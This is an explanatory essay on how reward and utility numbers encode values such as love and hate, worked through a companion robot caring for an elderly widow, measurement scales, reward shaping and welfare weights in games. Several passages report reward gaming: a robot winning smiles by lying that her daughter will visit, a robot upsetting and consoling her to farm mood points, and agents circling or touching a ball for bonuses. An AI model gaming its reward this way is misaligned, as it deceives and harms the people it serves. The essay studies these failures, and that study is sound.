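# How reward and utility numbers encode human values such as love and hate

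## Rewards, utilities and how learning systems use them

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine by scoring what it does. The score is a number, so designers who want to teach a human value such as love, hate, loyalty or freedom have to find a way to express it as a number. Suppose a company is building a companion robot for Ana, a widow of eighty-one who lives alone, and the designers want the robot to care about her. Their training software accepts only a number, so they must decide how many points the robot gains for a conversation that cheers her up and how many it loses for waking her at night.

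### Acts, outcomes and their numbers

A reward is a number that a learning system receives for an action or a reply, and training pushes the system to increase that number. Suppose the designers give a system 2 points for fetching Ana's glasses and take away 1 for interrupting her nap. If it does each once in a morning, its total reward is 2 − 1 = 1.

Designers rarely care about one act alone, so they train systems to maximize total reward over time. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Murphy (2025) multiplies each reward by a discount factor once for every step of delay. The factor is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes distant rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a robot that earns 1 now, nothing at the next step and 3 at the step after has a total of 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.43. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward would count, so training would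 give no credit for slow work such as winning Ana's trust.

The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, often a set of probabilities. Suppose that when Ana sighs, the robot speaks to her with probability 0.8 and stays silent with probability 0.2, and that speaking earns a reward of 2 while silence earns 0. The expected reward, the average over many sighs, is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. Training changes the policy but not the rewards. If speaking keeps earning more than silence, the robot becomes more likely to speak.

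Utility comes from another tradition, the theory of rational choice. A utility is a number that someone attaches to an outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If Ana would rather talk with her daughter than listen to music, and would rather listen to music than sit by a silent telephone, then the utilities could be 10, 6 and 2, because they follow her order of preference. There is disagreement about what preferences are. Many economists treat them only as patterns of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers and decision theorists treat them as judgements that explain choices. On the second view, a robot's preferences are harder to establish, because nobody can simply look up its judgements the way anyone can record its choices.

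Most choices have uncertain results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the daughter has a 70% chance of answering the robot's call, calling her has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Music is certain and has a utility of 6, so calling is the better choice. The order of the utilities is not enough to decide this. If music had a utility of 8, the three evenings would rank the same, but music would be the better choice.

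Murphy gives the textbook view that choosing the policy with the highest expected total reward is one instance of maximising expected utility. This view is mathematically convenient, but it can also lead people to read a reward as a statement of what the machine prefers, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

If Ana's robot can hold a conversation, it probably contains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, engineers use a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, to adjust the model to predict each token from the ones before. After "Ana misses her", a pretrained model might assign a probability of 0.3 to "daughter", 0.2 to "husband" and almost zero to "carburettor".

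Nobody has entered a value at this stage, but the model still learns a good deal about values because a writer's feelings affect the words that follow. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives the example that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. A system that predicts both messages well needs some internal record of the difference.

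A pretrained model only continues text, so to make it a companion, developers tune it, or train it further towards the conduct they want. They may begin with written examples of good replies. In tuning with a reward, the model instead generates its own reply to a prompt, such as Ana's remark that nobody has called all week. Each token counts as an act, and the model's token probabilities are its policy. If the tokens of a three-token reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 at successive steps, the probability of the whole reply is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

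In the common setup Murphy describes, every token except the last gets a reward of 0, and the last gets a single score for the whole reply. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring replies less probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving far from its original probabilities, because it can otherwise overfit to quirks of the score. Training leaves the model with a changed set of probabilities, which the robot in Ana's kitchen can run on without receiving any more rewards.

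### Where the number comes from

Someone still has to produce the reward for that reply to Ana. The most direct way is for a designer to write a rule. Rules work well where a computer can check success, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. Affection has no such test, so the designer is likely to settle for something measurable, perhaps a point for every smile. Smiles are decent evidence that Ana is content, but the robot can also get them by falsely telling her that her daughter will visit tomorrow.

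In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The smile belongs in the second group, but once it has its own number, the training procedure treats it just as it would treat Ana's happiness.

Rewards can also come from human judgement. People who cannot write a rule for a good reply can often say which of two replies they like better. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots. Neither poem is the correct answer, but readers still have preferences. Developers collect many such judgements and use them to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number for how good the reply is. They usually fit these scores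 to the judgements with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item. For example, a reward model might give 3.1 to "I'm here, tell me about her" and −0.4 to "A week without calls is statistically normal".

No designer picked those two figures, and it is hard to say exactly what they measure. Lambert is wary of them. He argues that such a model at best reduces many dimensions to a single number, and that the preferences behind it drift, even while one person works through a long series of examples. In some projects a language model makes the judgments instead, which is cheaper but adds another step between people's values and the number.

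An observer can also infer an agent's utilities from its choices. If Ana turns off her music whenever the telephone rings, an observer can reasonably assign calls a higher utility than music. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms make this kind of inference. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives an example of how the inference can fail. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. Researchers can also infer a machine's preferences from its choices. Anthropic measured the preferences of one version of Claude by presenting it with pairs of activities from a list of 64.

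These figures represent different things. The designer's +1 for a smile is an instruction to a training procedure, the 3.1 is an estimate of human approval, and the utility for telephone calls summarises a pattern of choices. They may well conflict, even for the same robot.

### Reward, utility and feeling

In everyday English, a reward is something people enjoy and therefore pursue. Lambert traces the technical term to research on animal learning. In one scientific sense, a reward is only a reinforcer, something that follows a response and strengthens it. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* points out that this use is purely operational and assumes nothing about the underlying psychology.

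Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, bases his argument on that drier sense of reward. Suppose the robot receives a reward after it brings Ana a blanket. On Turner's account, the reward strengthens the computations that led to the blanket, such as those that detect shivering or steer towards the cupboard. The process doesn't require the robot to represent the reward, let alone seek it. For Turner, a reward is an event in training that alters a network, so it can't be a utility, which expresses how good one outcome is relative to another.

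The essayist Gwern disputes this and has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, as the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* records. Some algorithms are proven to reach the policy with the highest total reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume conditions no real machine meets, since a robot that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself. He also limits his claim to one class of algorithms, though that class includes common methods for tuning language models. The dispute is about what trained systems end up pursuing. If Gwern is right, some systems have a utility that matches their reward, but the two would still differ in kind, because reward is used to train a system and utility describes what the trained system pursues.

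In people, the intrinsic reward of an outcome and its overall value can have opposite signs. De Font-Reaulx computes the value of an outcome as its intrinsic reward plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose a flu jab is worth −1 to Ana in itself, a bout of flu is worth −20, and the jab cuts her chance of flu from 0.3 to 0.1. The value of the jab is then −1 + (0.3 − 0.1) × 20 = 3, so she gets it even though she dislikes the needle. An observer who inferred reward directly from her choice would wrongly conclude that she enjoys injections.

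Feeling something about a reward is different from pursuing it, and most of the evidence for this comes from studies of the brain. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) separates "wanting", a pull towards a reward that depends on dopamine, from "liking", the pleasure itself, which small, separate sites in the brain generate. He cites research in which cocaine addicts worked for doses too low to produce any pleasure they could report. In another experiment, researchers flashed happy or angry faces at thirsty people, too briefly for them to notice. After happy faces, participants poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered more money for it. After angry faces, they poured, drank and offered less. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. The faces therefore affected how much people pursued the drink without producing any feeling they could report, although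 a mood questionnaire can miss a faint feeling.

Economists make the same distinction using two terms, which *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* presents alongside the neuroscience. Experienced utility is the pleasure an outcome brings. Decision utility is the weight the outcome has in choice, and it is the only one of the two that describes preferences.

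It is harder to tell whether machines feel anything, because there is no agreed test. Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and influence its behaviour, but said this does not show whether the model has feelings. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the answer depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a felt quality, language agents probably have none, but if it is an attitude such as desire, they may have some. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) argues that such systems have no valence (how positive or negative an emotion or judgement is) of their own, because engineers and reward models supply the valuations from outside. That conclusion depends heavily on the paper's definition, which requires valence to arise from a system's stake in its own persistence. Whether or not machines have feelings, +10 in a reward file is not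 evidence of affection, and −10 is not evidence of hatred.

### The assumption about sign and size

People who talk casually about reward and utility numbers often assume that a positive number means pursue, a negative number means avoid, and a larger magnitude means do so more strongly. On this view, reversing the sign reverses the behaviour, so a robot that assigns −10 to Ana's happiness would do the opposite of a robot that assigns it +10. If this is right, love and hate are one quantity with opposite signs, and anyone who can encode love can encode hate by changing the sign.

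The idea that reward numbers encode values has some support. In slides from 2026, de Font-Reaulx defines basic value as "a scalar that causally regulates motivation in proportion to its magnitude", which is close to the claim that a larger number represents a stronger value. Also, the robot that earns 2 points for fetching glasses tends to fetch them after training.

A reward or utility number affects behaviour only through a rule for choosing acts, and Murphy compares two such rules. The first picks the act with the highest estimated reward, apart from an occasional random pick. The second, the Boltzmann rule, makes each act's probability grow exponentially with its estimated reward. When two acts have estimates of 9 and 1, the first rule picks the better act with probability 0.95, and the Boltzmann rule picks it almost every time. When the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9, the first rule still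 picks the better act with probability 0.95, but the Boltzmann rule picks it with probability 0.55, which is close to chance.

Reversal works better in this example, because putting a minus sign before both estimates switches the favoured act under either rule. But a robot in Ana's kitchen has more than two possible acts. Reversing all the signs favours whichever act used to score lowest, which could be a cruel act or just a long silence, depending on the other options.

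## What the zero, the sign and the size of a number mean

The designers of Ana's robot need to know where the scale's zero comes from before they can tell what reversing a sign will do. A temperature of −5 degrees Celsius is 23 degrees Fahrenheit, so the same temperature can be negative on one scale and positive on another. But a length of zero is zero in every unit, and lengths can't be negative. Numbers for love and hate might behave like temperatures, like lengths or like neither.

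### Three kinds of scale

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how people can change the numbers without losing information. He was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure a sensation.

An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens gives the hardness of minerals as the classic case. If Ana loves her daughter more than her neighbour, and her neighbour more than her landlord, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 record this, and so do 100, 2 and −50. Neither list shows how much more she loves one person than another, and the −50 is not evidence that she hates her landlord.

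An interval scale also records how the gaps compare. The temperatures 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and on both scales the upper gap is twice the lower one. The ratios between the temperatures differ, however, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Stevens therefore calls it meaningless to say that one of these temperatures is twice another, and he treats the zero as a convention. An interval scale of affection could show that the step from Ana's neighbour to her daughter is twice the step from her landlord to her neighbour, but not that she loves her daughter twice as much as her neighbour, or that she hates anyone.

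Length is measured on a ratio scale, where zero means no length and the numbers can be changed only by multiplying them all by the same positive constant. If love were measured this way, zero would mean no love, and Ana could love her daughter twice as much as she loves her neighbour. The scale couldn't represent hate, though, because it would have no numbers below zero. A single scale for love and hate would need a true zero with numbers on both sides, like a bank balance. Converting a balance to another currency changes the size of a debt but never turns it into savings. Even this scale may be too simple, because someone can love and resent her brother at the same time.

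Stevens thought ratio scales for psychological quantities were rare. His example of one is loudness, for which observers judged the ratios between pairs of tones. A ratio scale of love would similarly need people who could judge that one affection is twice as strong as another.

The type of scale matters as soon as someone takes an average. Suppose Ana's family grades the warmth of two robots' visits but is sure only of the order of the grades. The first robot gets 2 and 4, an average of 3, and the second gets 0 and 5, an average of 2.5. If the family changes the top grade from 5 to 10, the order stays the same, but the second robot's average rises to 5 and is now the higher one. Stevens admitted that psychologists average such grades all the time, often with useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who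 use his types to design statistical software ignore both old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. Their objection is a reason not to treat the types as strict rules for statistics, but the family's averages are still unreliable because they depend on an arbitrary number for the top grade.

### How gambles measure the gaps

Utilities are at least ordinal, since preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to find how far apart those numbers should be. For example, a robot might prefer that Ana spend the evening laughing rather than dozing, and dozing rather than crying. An experimenter offers it a choice between a guaranteed evening of dozing and a lottery that yields laughter with probability *p* and crying otherwise. The robot takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the dozing when *p* is close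 to 0, and at some value in between it is indifferent. If that value is 0.4, dozing lies four tenths of the way from crying to laughter. With crying at 0 and laughter at 10, dozing must be 4.

This method assumes that the robot ranks gambles by their expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem derives that assumption from four conditions, or axioms, on the preferences themselves:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
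- **Transitivity:** an agent that finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities whose expected value ranks every gamble as the agent does. The theorem shows only that these numbers exist, so it gives no reason to think the agent calculates them or feels anything about them.

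Philosophers have questioned each of these conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the debates. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it with the option it started with and less money. Completeness is harder to defend when the options differ greatly. For example, it isn't obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

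The continuity axiom matters most for love. Many people say they would not accept even a tiny chance of death for ten dollars. According to the encyclopedia, though, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. A mother might say that no amount of money would justify any added risk to her child, though her behavior in traffic may well contradict this. But if she really had that preference, no finite utility for the child's life could represent it.

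The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw with a hundred tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets pay nothing in both options, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. If *u* is utility, the first choice implies that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500) + 0.01 × *u*($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. No set of utilities can satisfy both, so designers who want to copy people's values into a utility scale can expect some of those values not to fit.

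### Shifting, stretching and reversing the scale

Dozing had a utility of 4 only because someone had set crying at 0 and laughter at 10. If crying is set at −11 and laughter at −1, the same gamble gives dozing a utility of 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−11) = −7. Laughter, dozing and crying are then −1, −7 and −11 instead of 10, 4 and 0. Both sets of numbers express the same preferences, because each utility has dropped by 11 and the gaps between them are still 6 and 4.

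The general rule allows any positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number *a* and then adds the same constant *b*. The expected utility of every gamble then changes from *E* to *aE* + *b*, with *b* added only once because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1. Since *a* is positive and both numbers are the same for every gamble, the gambles stay in the same order.

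A robot can therefore be devoted to Ana even if all its utilities for her evenings are negative. Multiplying its utilities of −1, −7 and −11 by −1 gives 1, 7 and 11, which are all positive, but the robot now most prefers the evening on which she cries. Multiplying by −1 is not a positive affine transformation. It reverses every preference and leaves only indifference unchanged. A robot that doesn't care how Ana spends her evening gives every option the same utility, which can be any number, such as 7 or −50.

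The size of a utility is also uninformative on its own, since 100, 40 and 0 describe the same preferences as 10, 4 and 0. Utilities are even harder to compare between two agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two travellers who rank three cities alike and accept the same gambles. One may see the cities as ranging from a living hell to a dream come true, and the other may see them as ranging from quite bad to bad. So a robot with larger numbers in its file isn't necessarily more attached to Ana than a robot with smaller ones.

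Size does affect behaviour under the Boltzmann rule, where a robot picks an option estimated at 5.1 over one estimated at 4.9 with probability 0.55. Multiplying both estimates by ten raises that probability to 0.88, while adding ten to both leaves it at 0.55. Multiplying keeps the ranking the same but makes the robot follow it more consistently.

### When rewards add up over time

A constant added to each reward enters the total reward once for every scored step, and an agent may be able to choose how many steps there are. (The idea that a total of rewards can express any goal is called the reward hypothesis.)

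A robot might score −1 for each minute it is kind to Ana and −3 for each minute it is unkind. A designer who counted faults could easily arrive at these numbers. On a fixed ten-minute visit, kindness totals −10 and unkindness −30, so the best policy is to be kind throughout, even though every score is negative. If the robot can instead leave at any time and score 0 from then on, the best policy is to leave immediately, because that totals 0 rather than −10.

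If we now add 4 to the score of every minute with Ana, a kind minute earns 3 and an unkind one earns 1. On the fixed visit the totals are 30 and 10, still 20 apart, so the robot is kind as before. For the robot that is free to leave, the best choice is now to stay and be kind, because that earns 30 and leaving earns 0.

| Added to each minute | Ten kind minutes | Ten unkind minutes | Leaving at once | Best policy | Best policy if the robot can't be kind |
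|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −30 | 0 | Leave | Leave |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 0 | Stay and be kind | Leave |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 0 | Stay and be kind | Stay and be unkind |

Adding 2 would have been enough to keep the robot there. The choice between 2 and 4 matters only if the robot can't be kind, perhaps because of a fault in its speech software. Such a robot leaves if 2 is added, but stays and is unkind for ten minutes if 4 is added. By choosing the constant, the designers have decided, possibly without noticing, whether bad company is better for Ana than none.

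A constant shift is harmless when the agent's actions can't change the number of scored steps. The fixed visit meets this condition. So does a task that never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 4 to every step raises every policy's total by 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, which sums to 40. The shift is also harmless for a language model that gets one score per reply, because the constant is added only once, whatever the reply's length. If developers instead added a positive constant for each token, training would favour long replies.

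Adding a constant to every step's reward can change behaviour when the agent can end, skip or prolong the scored steps. A robot that loses 1 point for each step on its way to Ana's room scores higher by arriving sooner. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes every step earn 1 point, so without discounting the robot can earn more by wandering the corridor forever than by arriving.

The choice of zero also determines what a robot does when the signs of its scores are reversed, because reversal makes its least preferred option its most preferred. The robot that stays and is kind has scores of 3 for a kind minute, 1 for an unkind one and 0 for leaving. Reversed, these become −3, −1 and 0, so the robot leaves rather than staying and being unkind. The original robot, which left at once, has reversed scores of 1, 3 and 0, so it stays for the full ten minutes and is unkind.

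### Rewards for making progress

A robot that earns points only when Ana is cheerful may take a long time to discover how to cheer her up, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. But if the robot gains 3 points whenever her mood improves and loses nothing when it worsens, it can score well by repeatedly upsetting and consoling her. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

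Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind of addition that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from one state to another, it receives an extra reward:

extra reward = discount factor × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Suppose Ana's moods have potentials of 0 for tearful, 3 for calm and 6 for cheerful, with no discounting. Moving her from calm to cheerful adds 3 to the robot's reward and moving her back subtracts 3, so the robot gains nothing by upsetting her and then consoling her. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011), compares the potential to the height of a landscape, where no round trip produces a net gain.

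Klassen (2016) gives the example, in lecture slides, of a bicycle heading for a goal. Each move scores -1 and reaching the goal scores 100. A designer then adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now scores 2 and a move back scores -1, so each pair gains 1, and the bicycle does better by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported this behaviour in a real learner in 1998. It circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal and had not punished it for driving away. In Klassen's example, a potential that rises by 3 at each stage removes the problem, because it also subtracts 3 for a move back. That move then scores -4, and the pair loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

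*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general reason, using Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of such tasks. The potentials of the states in between cancel out, so the new total equals the old one, plus the discounted potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, and in an endless task with discounting and bounded potentials, the term for the last state shrinks to zero. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best either. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of change may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer can assume something more about the task.

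*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that in tasks that end, an extra term remains in the total reward, and a robot that can choose how to finish could act to increase that term. Setting the potential of the end state to 0 removes the problem.

The same rule explains why adding 4 to each minute changed what the robot did. If the potential is −4 for each minute left in the visit, it starts at −40 and reaches 0 when the visit ends. Each minute spent with Ana raises the potential by 4, which gives the robot the extra 4 points. Leaving at once raises it by 40, which gives the robot 40 points. The totals are then 40 for leaving, 30 for a kind visit and 10 for an unkind one. Each is 40 higher than the original total, so the robot still leaves. The designers added the 4 points a minute but left out the points for leaving, so their robot stayed.

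Shaping that preserves the best policy can still change how fast an agent finds it. Wiewiora showed that shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with different estimates of how good each state is. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective, depending on the learner's initial estimates and the task's own rewards. Where the zero is placed can therefore affect learning even when it doesn't change the best policy.

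### Candidates for a real zero

One choice of potential makes the sign almost meaningless. Klassen points out that if each state's potential equals the best total obtainable from it, the best total from every state becomes 0. A robot that always treated Ana as well as possible would have a total of 0 both on her best day and on the day of a funeral, and any mistake would bring the total below 0. If some zero does separate good from bad for an agent, something other than the reward file must determine it.

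Non-existence is one candidate for the zero point. On this view, a life is above zero if the one living it would rather prolong it than end it. This is intuitive and doesn't depend on how anyone labels the rewards. But a man in constant pain may want to go on living because his children need him, so his preference for more life doesn't show that the life feels good to him. A woman who knew the exact date of her death and couldn't change it would still tell pleasure from pain. The definition is also hard to apply to simple learning systems, which have no concept of death and nothing that corresponds to the choice between prolonging life and ending it.

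Ending the episode is a more practical candidate for the zero point, because an observer can see whether an agent stays or leaves. The robot that leaves for 0 shows that an exit can affect behaviour, and experimenters have begun to estimate zero points for language models from their choices. But staying only shows that an agent prefers it to whatever follows the exit. One person may stay in a cold house because the street is colder, and another may stay because there is a party inside. A designer could reproduce either person's behaviour with rewards that are all positive or all negative. This zero is also undefined for agents that have no exit.

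The remaining candidate for zero is the reward the agent expected. A reward of 3 counts as −2 if the agent expected 5, and as +2 if it expected 1. Training methods that use advantages rely on a similar comparison. A strength of this zero is that adding 4 to every reward leaves the difference unchanged, because what an experienced agent expects also rises by 4. But it gives odd results as an account of good and bad. A prisoner who expects a severe beating and gets a milder one scores above zero. If Ana's daughter rings every evening at six, the call itself scores zero, however much Ana enjoys it.

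## Writing love and hate as a weight on another person's welfare

The most direct way to write love or hate as a number is to put the number in front of somebody else's payoff:

utility = own payoff + λ × the other's payoff

A payoff is what someone gets out of a situation for themselves, not counting their feelings about anyone else. The welfare weight λ (lambda) on another person's payoff is positive for benevolence, negative for malevolence and zero for indifference. A robot with a weight of 0.5 on Ana's payoff will give up 1 point of its own payoff for anything that gives her more than 2.

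Changing the scale of Ana's payoffs doesn't change whether this weight, λ, is positive, zero or negative. If the designers add 10 to all her payoffs, every option gains 10λ and the robot chooses as before. If they measure her payoffs in units half as large, her figures double and λ must halve to keep the robot's behaviour the same, but a positive λ stays positive. The sign of λ is therefore more informative than the sign of a utility. The size of λ is harder to interpret, because someone has to decide how many of the robot's points equal one of Ana's, and preferences alone don't settle that.

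The size of the weight λ matters when the robot loses points by acting. Suppose the robot loses 1 point by fetching Ana's tea, and she gains 4. The robot fetches it only if 4λ is more than 1, so λ must be above 1/4. If the robot hides the tea, it also loses 1 point and Ana loses 2, so it does that only if λ is below −1/2. With any weight between −1/2 and 1/4, it leaves the tea where it is. If the robot lost no points for either act, only the sign of λ would matter, and weights of +0.01 and −0.01 would lead to opposite acts.

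### Two thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ana's robot and her neighbour's robot share a charging point, and each can take a short charge or a long one. If both take a short charge, they get 3 points each. If one takes a long charge and the other a short one, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both take a long charge, the fuse blows and they get 1 each. A robot that counts only its own payoff does better with the long charge whatever the other does, so two such robots get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, where taking the short charge is cooperation and taking the long one is defection.

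If a robot puts a weight of λ on the other player's payoff, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if λ is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1 + λ, so cooperating is better if λ is above 1/4.

| λ | Cooperate or defect against a cooperator | Best act | Cooperate or defect against a defector | Best act |
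|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.4 or 5 | Defect | −1 or 0.8 | Defect |
| 0.2 | 3.6 or 5 | Defect | 1 or 1.2 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 4.5 or 5 | Defect | 2.5 or 1.5 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 6 or 5 | Cooperate | 5 or 2 | Cooperate |

Weights of +0.2 and −0.2 produce the same behaviour, so nobody could tell mild goodwill from mild ill will by watching this game. Oddly, a robot with a weight of 0.5 gives way to a neighbour who defects but takes advantage of one who cooperates. This is because the robot loses 1 point and the neighbour gains 4 when it gives way to a defector, whereas it loses 2 points and the neighbour gains 3 when it gives way to a cooperator.

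People seem to have such weights. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) asked participants to choose between two random ways of dividing points with a passive stranger. Most put a positive weight on the stranger's payoff, but they weighted their own about nine times as heavily. A λ of one ninth is below both thresholds, so someone with no other motive would defect. Yet people regularly cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas played only once, as Jamison (2011) points out in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*. Either the weight varies with the situation or people have other motives as well, and Stanley, Zhang and Lewis did need further terms, including two for inequality, to fit their participants' choices.

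The weight on a spouse is presumably larger. UVA Magazine's *Love Among Equations* describes a study in which economists modelled marriage as bargaining over its gains and predicted too many divorces. They concluded that they had left out love, which makes each spouse happier when the other is happy. They reached this explanation after the prediction failed, so it is plausible, but the study barely tests it.

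### Caring about happiness instead of payoffs

If Romeo is glad because Juliet is happy, Jamison argues, then his utility should depend on her utility and not just on her payoff. But her utility may depend on his. Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for their payoffs, *a* for the weight he puts on her utility and *b* for the weight she puts on his:

*u*₁ = *x*₁ + *a*·*u*₂

*u*₂ = *x*₂ + *b*·*u*₁

Putting the second equation into the first gives *u*₁ = *x*₁ + *a*·*x*₂ + *ab*·*u*₁. Collecting the *u*₁ terms and dividing gives

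*u*₁ = (*x*₁ + *a*·*x*₂) / (1 − *ab*)

The economist Theodore Bergstrom used this couple in a 1989 paper, *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*. His Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. They wear flimsy clothing over "abdominal hedonimeters", pleasure gauges on their bellies, so each can see how happy the other is. Suppose each gets a payoff of 1 from dinner and both weights are 0.5. Each then has a utility of 1.5 / 0.75 = 2. Working in steps gives the same answer. Romeo starts at 1, sees that Juliet is at 1 and rises to 1.5. Juliet has also risen to 1.5, so he rises to 1.75, then 1.875, and so on towards 2.

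With both weights at 2, the formula gives Romeo and Juliet each a utility of 3 / (−3) = −1, even though they love each other and both ate a good dinner. If better food raises Romeo's payoff from 1 to 4, his utility falls to −2 and Juliet's to −3. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, take a similar example from earlier work by Bergstrom and David Pearce and call its solution absurd.

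The steps now run 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing without limit. Each unit of Romeo's pleasure passes to Juliet and comes back to him multiplied by *ab*, so in total it is worth 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² and so on. When *ab* is 0.25, the terms shrink and the sum is 1/(1 − *ab*). When *ab* is 4, they grow and there is no finite sum, but the formula still gives −1/3. The reversed sign comes from using the formula where it doesn't apply, so it is no evidence that great love turns into hate. Software that solved the two equations directly could still do damage, because it would use the −1 and rank a burnt dinner above a good one. If both weights are exactly 1, the equations have no solution, because each lover would have to be happier than the other.

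Very strong mutual hate produces the same error. If both weights are −2, the formula becomes (2*x*₂ − *x*₁) / 3, and each enemy appears to want the other to eat well. Jamison avoids such results by defining utility as the limit of the steps, so utility is undefined when the steps have no limit. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies more generally when utilities that depend on each other have a unique solution.

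When *ab* is below 1, this feedback doesn't change what the two people choose. The divisor 1 − *ab* is then a positive constant, so Romeo ranks every pair of dinners as he would if he simply put a weight of *a* on Juliet's payoff. The thresholds for the charging point stay at 2/3 and 1/4.

Dislike can lead one person to put a positive weight on another's payoff. Suppose Ana puts a weight of −0.5 on her landlord's utility, he puts −0.5 on a tax inspector's, and all other weights between people are zero. Ana's utility is then her own payoff, minus half the landlord's payoff, plus a quarter of the inspector's. Ana has never met the inspector, but his payoff has a positive weight in her utility because she dislikes the landlord and the landlord dislikes him.

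### Games of love and hate

Ray and Vohra proved that in one class of situations, whether people love or hate each other makes no difference to how wasteful their outcomes are, though it seems natural to expect hate to lead to more waste. Their theorem is that "every equilibrium of a game of love and hate is Pareto optimal". An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. It is Pareto optimal if no other set of choices would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

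The conditions are strict:

- Each person's utility depends only on their own action and on the others' utilities. Nobody's action affects anyone else directly.
- For any set of actions, the utilities have exactly one solution and can't feed on each other without limit. This must also hold within any smaller group when the utilities of everyone outside it stay fixed.
- A small change in one person's utility never makes another's jump.

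Two sisters who dislike each other cook in separate kitchens, and each puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's utility. Each resents the other's good dinner but can only choose her own, and a better dinner of her own always raises her utility, so both cook as well as they can. They could not both gain by agreeing to cook badly. If each gives up 1 unit of pleasure, each loses 1 directly and regains only half of what the other loses. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto optimal, but this is a weak form of success because it counts pleasure in a sister's bad dinner as a benefit like any other.

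The charging point breaks the first condition because a long charge harms the other robot directly, whether or not the charging robot enjoys it. Ray and Vohra show that one can write the prisoner's dilemma in their form, but only with utilities that break one of the other conditions. Ray and Vohra don't suggest that games of love and hate are common.

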